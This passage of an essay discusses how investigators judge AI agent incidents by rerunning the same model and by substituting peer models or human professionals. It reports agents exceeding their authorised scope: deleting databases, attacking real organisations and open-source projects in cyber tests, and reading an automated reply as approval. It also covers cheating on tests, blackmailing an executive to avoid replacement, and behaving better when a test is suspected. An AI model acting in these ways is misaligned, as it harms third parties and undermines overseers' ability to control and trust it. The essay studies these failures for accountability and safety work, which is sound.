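To find out why their predictions failed, the researchers also resampled the same model by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own release. Since the model and the source of the conversations matched, any remaining gap had to come mainly from how they ran the test, which accounted for most of their largest errors. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software used for the reruns and the software used for real customers, and say they have since fixed it. Without such differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

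Williams and colleagues worked at the company that made the model and ran the service, and their estimate of a rate could still be off by a factor of 20. An outside investigator with an incomplete log could easily do worse. The interval of 21 to 40 percent around 30 deletions in 100 covers only sampling error, not differences between the rerun and the original conditions. The best check is to rerun some ordinary cases whose real rates are known, as Williams and colleagues did.

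Agents are harder to rerun than chatbots because their tools depend on the outside world. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools for about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI employees. This model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from the right date, records of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. They then had a judge model try to pick out the real run from pairs of one real and one simulated run. The judge chose the simulated run 49.5 percent of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing, compared with 11.6 percent when the simulating model did not have these resources.

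Reruns of GPT-5.4 in this setting also misbehaved about as often as the real runs did, which is better evidence than fooling a judge. But the original run is a less useful guide when a rerun takes a very different path, because the imitator has to invent more of what the tools returned. An investigator would face this problem with a harmful run whose reruns mostly turned out well.

Developers also reuse failures to test whether a fix has worked. OpenAI paused internal deployment of a long-running model after several incidents and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that improvements on those tests led to safer behavior in real use. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, Anthropic resampled transcripts from its coding agent and found Claude Mythos Preview less destructive than Claude Opus 4.6.

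Very rare failures remain a problem. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10 percent. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, which works only if someone can guess which conversations are risky. Investigators of an incident have an advantage because they already know one situation in which the failure happened.

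### Does the agent notice that it is in a test?

A model can behave better when it knows it is being tested, just as a person may follow a rule they usually ignore when an inspector is watching. OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. If an agent deletes a customer's database during real work but recognizes the rerun as a test, it might behave better in the rerun and make the original deletion look like a fluke.

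A model is less likely to suspect a test when it is given a real record than when it is given a scenario researchers wrote from scratch. Williams and colleagues showed complete transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation or ordinary use. The copies labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. Many of these judgments seemed to be based on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. When GPT-5.2 continued real conversations, all three of the study's measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their real-world values.

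A model can recognize a test in a finished transcript without thinking about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people might monitor or grade it in 0.12 percent of real conversations, compared with 62 to 76 percent of cases in two groups of alignment evaluations. An investigator who rebuilt an incident as a tidy artificial scenario could therefore be sampling an agent that thinks about its graders in most runs, when the original agent almost certainly did not think about them.

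A model that notices a scenario is artificial doesn't always act differently. In the experiment where Kimi K2.5 edited an email to investors, it sometimes wrote that the situation might be a test, but it disclosed the surveillance about as often in those runs as in the others. Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that only suspects a simulation from one that also works out what the test is measuring. A model that doesn't know what the evaluators want has no obvious way to please them. Investigators can check for an effect by comparing the rate of harmful actions in continuations that mention a test with the rate in those that don't. The check is imperfect because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

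For some incidents, the aim is to preserve the model's suspicion that it is in a test or simulation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation, and Claude Mythos 5 mostly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. If a rerun convinced these models that they were doing ordinary work for a customer, it would measure how often they cause harm in a different situation from the one under investigation.

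## Can the substitution test be run with other models or with people?

Johnston asked what a comparable person would have done, so the closer counterpart of his test is to put a different model in the agent's place. The investigator chooses a peer model, one comparable to the agent in capability, role and access, and gives it the same instructions, tools, files and time. After many runs, they compare its rate of harmful actions with the agent's.

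Running the test with other models can settle whether the situation or the agent's own model is the main problem, which sampling the same model leaves open. If an agent deletes a database in 90 of 100 runs and other models do so in 85, the situation looks like the main problem, but if the other models do so in only 2, the agent's model does.

The most informative comparisons so far come from cybersecurity tests in which agents attacked targets they weren't supposed to touch.

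### Seventeen actions against two

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced models can do, gave seven models a hacking challenge on two simulated networks, with 122 runs in total. It let the agents use the internet freely and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it.

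Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for 2. These counts aren't directly comparable, because AISI ran the two models different numbers of times and a single long run can contain many actions. It is fairer to count the runs in which each model took at least one action of this kind, which gives 9 for Mythos 5 and 1 for Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate |
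|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs behind the gap between Mythos 5 and Sol were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity. If the runs had been independent and the two models had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would appear about 2 percent of the time. If the nine runs amounted to three independent decisions, the comparison would be 3 in 43 against 1 in 35, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

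Some runs also had a mistake in the prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. If Mythos 5 had more than its share of those runs, the mistake explains part of its rate. It can't explain all of it, though, because agents sometimes went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

### The September simulation

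AISI ran its next comparison entirely in simulation, so no agent could reach a real system. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, again with the filters off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on, in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none.

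Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs, and the strength of the comparison depends heavily on it. The percentages could come from as few as 24 runs of Astra with 7 attacks and 16 runs of Sol with 1. At those counts, two equally dangerous models would show a gap at least this large about 11 percent of the time. If each model had 48 runs, the smallest equal number that fits both percentages, the chance of such a gap would be below 1 percent. GPT-5.5's zero is even weaker evidence, because Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that it came from a smaller set of tests.

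The situation mattered as well as the model. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that anything not listed was out of scope, Astra's rate fell substantially, but it still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

The models also stopped facing the same circumstances partway through. Astra, which had the highest rate of attacks, often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so they never received the reply. An investigator who compared only the rates would miss that a badly designed reply may have contributed to Astra's attacks.

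### Can the ranking reverse?

OpenAI's own tests ranked the same two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent. According to Financial Express, Astra also triggered about half as many of the more serious warnings of misaligned behavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. OpenAI concludes that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

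OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Socket, a software security company, complains that the launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the accompanying system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, does describe them. The two results could both be right, since Astra may behave better in most situations and worse in the kind that AISI built. An investigator therefore needs the peer's rate in the situation where the incident happened, rather than a general comparison of which model is safer.

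Anthropic came closer to this by replaying three of its own incidents with nine of its models. It stopped each recorded run just before a harmful action and measured how often each model declined to go ahead on the next turn. The table instead shows the approximate share of replays in which the model went ahead.

| Recorded run | Original model | Other eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to uploading malicious software | 77% | Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 at 0%, Mythos 5.1 at 15%, Opus 4.8 at 20%, most others 33–47% |
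| Internal research model, about to attack neighboring systems | Nearly 100% | Three at 15–25%, five at 62–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, on finding a real company's website | 83% | Mythos 5.1 at 18%, two at about half, most others 59–80% |

Mythos 5 clearly fails the substitution test here, because no peer went ahead even half the time. Opus 4.7 roughly passes, since most of its peers would have carried on too. The internal model's result depends on which peer the investigator picks. It looks reckless compared with Claude Opus 4.6, which went ahead in about 15 percent of replays, but ordinary compared with Opus 5, which nearly always went ahead. Yet Opus 5 never went ahead in the Mythos 5 case, so a model with a perfect record in one incident can be among the worst in another.

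The same test can apply to good behavior, such as the internal model's decision to stop its attack. When Anthropic replayed several turns from that point, the internal model stopped in about 5.5 percent of attempts, Mythos 5.1 in about 14 percent, and Mythos 5 in less than 1 percent. The other six models never stopped. Stopping was evidently hard for all of them, so it would be unfair to single out the internal model for usually failing to stop.

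### Who should take the agent's place?

In Reason's tree, the substitute must be equally competent and comparably qualified. A model has at least four possible substitutes, and they are useful for answering different practical questions.

- The previous version shows whether an update introduced the problem, which matters to a developer deciding whether to withdraw it.
- A rival's model shows whether a customer would have been safer with another supplier. Anthropic's replays can't show this, because all nine models were its own.
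- A reference model, chosen for its good record in similar situations, shows whether safe behavior was achievable.
- A skilled human shows whether a competent professional could do the job safely as the company had set it up.

An agent that does worse than a reference model hasn't necessarily failed Johnston's test, just as a nurse doesn't fail it by being less careful than the best nurse in the hospital. Comparing the agent with a reference model comes closer to showing what the agent could have done than what most agents would have done. An investigator should also name the peers before running the test. Otherwise, as with the internal model, someone who wants a particular verdict can usually find a peer to support it.

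The date of the comparison also matters. In 2025 Anthropic researchers compared 16 models in fictional company scenarios where an agent could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The highest blackmail rate was 96 percent. A year later, *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) studied a new prompt for ethical reasoning, using four models from three companies in its main experiment. It reported that its tests of this kind of misbehavior were "saturated", meaning that scores had reached the limit of the test, presumably because the models almost never took the harmful action. The models may have become safer or learned to handle a well-known type of test.

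A model that blackmailed an executive might look typical compared with other models of its time but alarming compared with models released a year later. To judge its developer, an investigator should compare it with models from the time of the incident, since nobody could have deployed one that didn't exist yet. To decide what to do next, it makes more sense to compare it with the models available now.

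### A weaker model may never reach the choice

A peer can have a low harmful-action rate because it refuses to do harm or because it isn't capable enough to find the opportunity. The September comparison is open to both explanations. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in another AISI test, where models had to take control of a well-defended simulated company network without being told how, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The published September rates count only completed attacks, so Sol may have attempted attacks more than 6.3 percent of the time and failed at some.

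Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, give a formula that separates the two explanations. They studied conflicts in which a model can protect a goal it has been given only by doing something harmful. A run is resolved if the model either does the harmful thing or refuses and accepts the loss of the goal. Then

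harmful-action rate = share of runs resolved × share of resolved runs that are harmful.

Suppose Astra recognized an opportunity to attack in every run of the September simulation and Sol in only 10 percent. Astra would then have attacked in 29.2 percent of the runs where it recognized the opportunity, and Sol in 63 percent. Nobody has reported the actual recognition rates, but this example shows that the less capable model could be more inclined to attack despite its lower overall attack rate.

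Jaipersaud and Creager tested only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so their results don't compare peers. In their simulated agent tasks, the harmful-action rate was low mostly because runs never reached a resolution, and to a lesser extent because the model refused. The rate fell further when the model had to discover more of the facts itself. An investigator who gives the peer model a summary of the incident, instead of having it search through files, could therefore measure a higher harmful-action rate than the peer would have in the real situation.

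Before using the formula, an investigator should change how it treats runs in which the model escalates the problem or finds a safe alternative. Jaipersaud and Creager count these as unresolved, along with runs in which the model never notices the conflict. This suits their purpose, but a substitute who stops and calls a supervisor has given a clear answer to Johnston's question. The investigator should instead count runs that end in escalation or a safe alternative as cases where the peer saw the choice and avoided the harm. They should also record failed attempts separately from completed ones, because a failed attack on a stranger's server is still evidence of disposition.

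The investigator can sometimes put the weaker model in a fairer position by starting it at the point where the opportunity is already visible. But another model has usually written everything up to that point.

### Can a peer continue someone else's work?

A peer that the investigator starts in the middle of a recorded run inherits plans and mistakes it might never have made. This is a milder version of giving the substitute pilot the misheard altitude. In the Mythos 5 case, each peer received a record in which the agent had already accessed the real internet and was describing it as a simulation. A more careful peer might have stopped well before that.

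Anthropic warns about this, and also that most of its replays sampled only one turn. Having a peer continue a record it didn't write can make the peer look worse than it is, because models tend to continue whatever is underway. It can also make the peer look better, because the peer may treat the record as another model's work and criticize it more freely. The original model was the least likely to stop in the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 cases, and close to the least likely in the third case. Those models may have had unusually bad dispositions in those situations, or models may be more willing to continue their own work than another model's.

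Some evidence comes from experiments in which Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into a model's reasoning to see whether these would deter it from blackmail. Sentences from another model had little effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. This suggests that models may ignore reasoning they wouldn't have produced. However, sentences from the same model's other runs also had little effect, so the problem may be that the inserted text didn't fit its surroundings. A complete record from another model is at least coherent, so it might influence a peer more than one stray sentence would.

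The peer can instead start from the beginning and make its own choices. Anthropic also tested this, in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident where the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30 percent. No model was continuing another's work, so the gap supports the view that Mythos 5 was unusual. The results also show that single-turn replays could make a peer look much safer than it is, since Opus 5 never went ahead when it took over Mythos 5's run but was willing to do something comparably harmful in almost a third of its own runs.

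A peer that starts from the beginning may never reach the situation that mattered, in which case the investigator learns nothing about how it would have handled it. The most useful design is probably to run the test both from the beginning and from the branch point. The rate from the beginning shows how often a peer would have caused the harm at all, and the rate from the branch point shows how it handles the decision once it gets there. A large difference between the two means that the peer's earlier choices either protected it or led it into trouble.

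### Do models make the same mistakes for the same reasons?

If several nurses say they would have acted the same way, the situation probably led to the action, because the nurses differ in most other ways. Models differ less from one another because their developers train them on much of the same public text, use similar methods and often reward them for passing similar tests. A group of models may therefore agree because they share a flaw.

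AISI found a good example when it checked its cybersecurity tests for cheating. The rules were clear and each task had a legitimate solution, but The Decoder reports that all five models tested, from two companies, used shortcuts, workarounds or actions that the rules explicitly prohibited.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
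| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The result depends on whether the substitution test uses "would" or "could". A model that cheated fails Johnston's version, because a peer probably would not have cheated on any given run, but it passes the version in Reason's tree, because every peer could have. The similar rates don't show that the tests were at fault, because they could equally mean that both companies' training rewards success by any available route.

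An investigator also can't tell from overall rates whether the models cheated on the same tasks. Two models that each cheat on 10 percent of tasks will both cheat on about 1 percent if their failures are independent, but on the same 10 percent if they share all their weaknesses. The investigator can measure this overlap by giving both models the same large set of tasks. The greater the overlap, the less evidence each additional peer adds. By the formula for effective sample size, eight peers whose behavior has a correlation of 0.5 provide less evidence than two independent ones.

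A measured correlation between models' failures could mean that the models share a flaw or that the tasks are misleading. To tell which, the investigator needs a substitute that is competent at the job but wasn't trained the way these models were. The substitute could be a model trained by unusual methods, if one is good enough, but otherwise it has to be a person.

### Putting a person in the agent's seat

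Investigators could run the test with people for many agent incidents. In the Replit case, they could give experienced engineers a copy of the database, the same order not to change anything and the same empty query results, then watch what they do. This would avoid the problem that Milgram exposed, because the engineers would be acting, while a peer jury only predicts how its members would act. None of the comparisons above tested people this way.

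People are expensive and slow substitutes. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. On the defended company network, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so 100 such runs would cost about $43,000 and could run in parallel. A hundred engineers would each need a full working week. With 20 engineers, even if none of them deleted the database, the investigator could rule out only deletion rates above about 14 percent. The investigator also couldn't retest an engineer under the same conditions, because the engineer would remember the first attempt.

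People also find different things difficult than models do. An engineer might lose track of a log thousands of lines long that a model would read in seconds, but notice immediately that a command is about to erase a whole drive. If the engineers avoid the harm, it may be because they work slowly enough to notice the danger. That would be useful to know for a company that chose an agent for its speed, but it wouldn't show that the model was careless by the standards of models.

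The human comparison is strongest where the agent lacked an instruction that a professional wouldn't need. OpenAI points out that AISI never told the agents how they could and couldn't use the open internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. A human security tester would presumably not need to be told that an exercise on a simulated network didn't include deceiving strangers. AISI had expected something similar of the models, and says it had not previously been clear that trained models needed such instructions. If a professional would have filled the gap, the missing instruction explains the behavior but doesn't excuse it. AISI should still have added the instruction once it had reason to doubt that the models would manage without it.

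### Reading the two rates together

An investigator who has both the agent's own rate and the peers' rate can usually work out where to look for a repair.

| | Peers often do it | Peers rarely do it |
|---|---|---|
| Same model often does it | The situation invites the error, or the models share a flaw. Fix the instructions, tools or access, then try a person or a very different model. | The model is unusually prone to the error. Retrain it, replace it or restrict what it can do. |
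| Same model rarely does it | The agent is better than its peers but was unlucky in a dangerous situation. Fix the situation and keep the model. | The failure is rare for everyone. Rely on general protection such as backups and approval for deletions. |

The Mythos 5 incident belongs in the top right and the Opus 4.7 incident mostly in the top left. The Opus 4.7 placement matches what Anthropic found when it edited the record of that incident and replayed it. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 percent of unedited replays. Adding a notice on the company's system that access was forbidden reduced this to about 23 percent, and the model's actions in those replays were mostly limited to reading. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. A clear statement of what was off limits would probably have prevented that incident and helped most of the other models too.

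The bottom left cell is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database in a situation where it does so 5 percent of the time and its peers do so 60 percent of the time. The company would naturally want to switch to another supplier, but switching would make a repeat far more likely.

"Often" and "rarely" have no fixed boundary, because the table is about the relative size of the two rates. A company that runs an agent a million times a month can't ignore a failure just because it belongs in the bottom row. The investigator also needs enough runs to determine which cell the case belongs in. If the agent makes the deletion in 3 of 10 runs and its peers make it in 1 of 10, the case could belong almost anywhere in the table.

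### "Any other system would have done it"

A developer whose model fails in a way that rival models would have too might hope for the same protection that Johnston's test gives a nurse.

In the recent incidents, AISI, which evaluated the models but did not build them, comes closest to making this defense. It says that its decisions to allow internet access and switch off the filters were "common practice" in tests of advanced models. This is a claim about what other evaluators would have done, so Johnston's test applies directly, and AISI may well pass. But under the English rule for employers, following a recognized practice doesn't excuse a failure to keep up with new knowledge. AISI comes close to conceding such a failure. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable.

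The defense is harder for a developer to make than for the nurse. Her colleagues' errors suggest that she couldn't reasonably have been expected to avoid hers, but when rival models fail in a known way, the developer has been warned. The more widespread the failure, the harder it is for the developer to claim that nobody could have foreseen it. The developer also had months to test its own model for the same failure before release, while the nurse had a few seconds in front of a shelf.

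Average behavior is also a poor standard when the whole group behaves badly. The five models in AISI's cheating study cheated in 11 percent of runs on average. Claude Mythos Preview cheated less often than that, but still in about one run in 13. If the average model set the standard, all the developers could meet it without improving anything, just as workers in a trade can when they all take the same shortcut.

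A developer accused of negligent training can fairly reply that the law doesn't demand the impossible, and perhaps nobody yet knows how to train a capable model that never cheats. But the developer also chose whether to release the model, what access to recommend and what to tell customers. If every available model sometimes goes beyond its instructions, a reasonable developer would plan for that with restrictions and monitoring, as a hospital plans for nurses who will occasionally pick up the wrong vial.

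What the developer already knew should count too, as it does for professionals under English law. Anthropic says its earlier reports on its models described milder forms of the same two problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. It also says that it had no warning of anything this severe from its pre-release tests, and that it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Whether it should have tried one depends on how naturally the idea followed from what it had already seen. Comparing its model with other models can't answer that, so it is better to compare Anthropic with other developers who had the same warnings.
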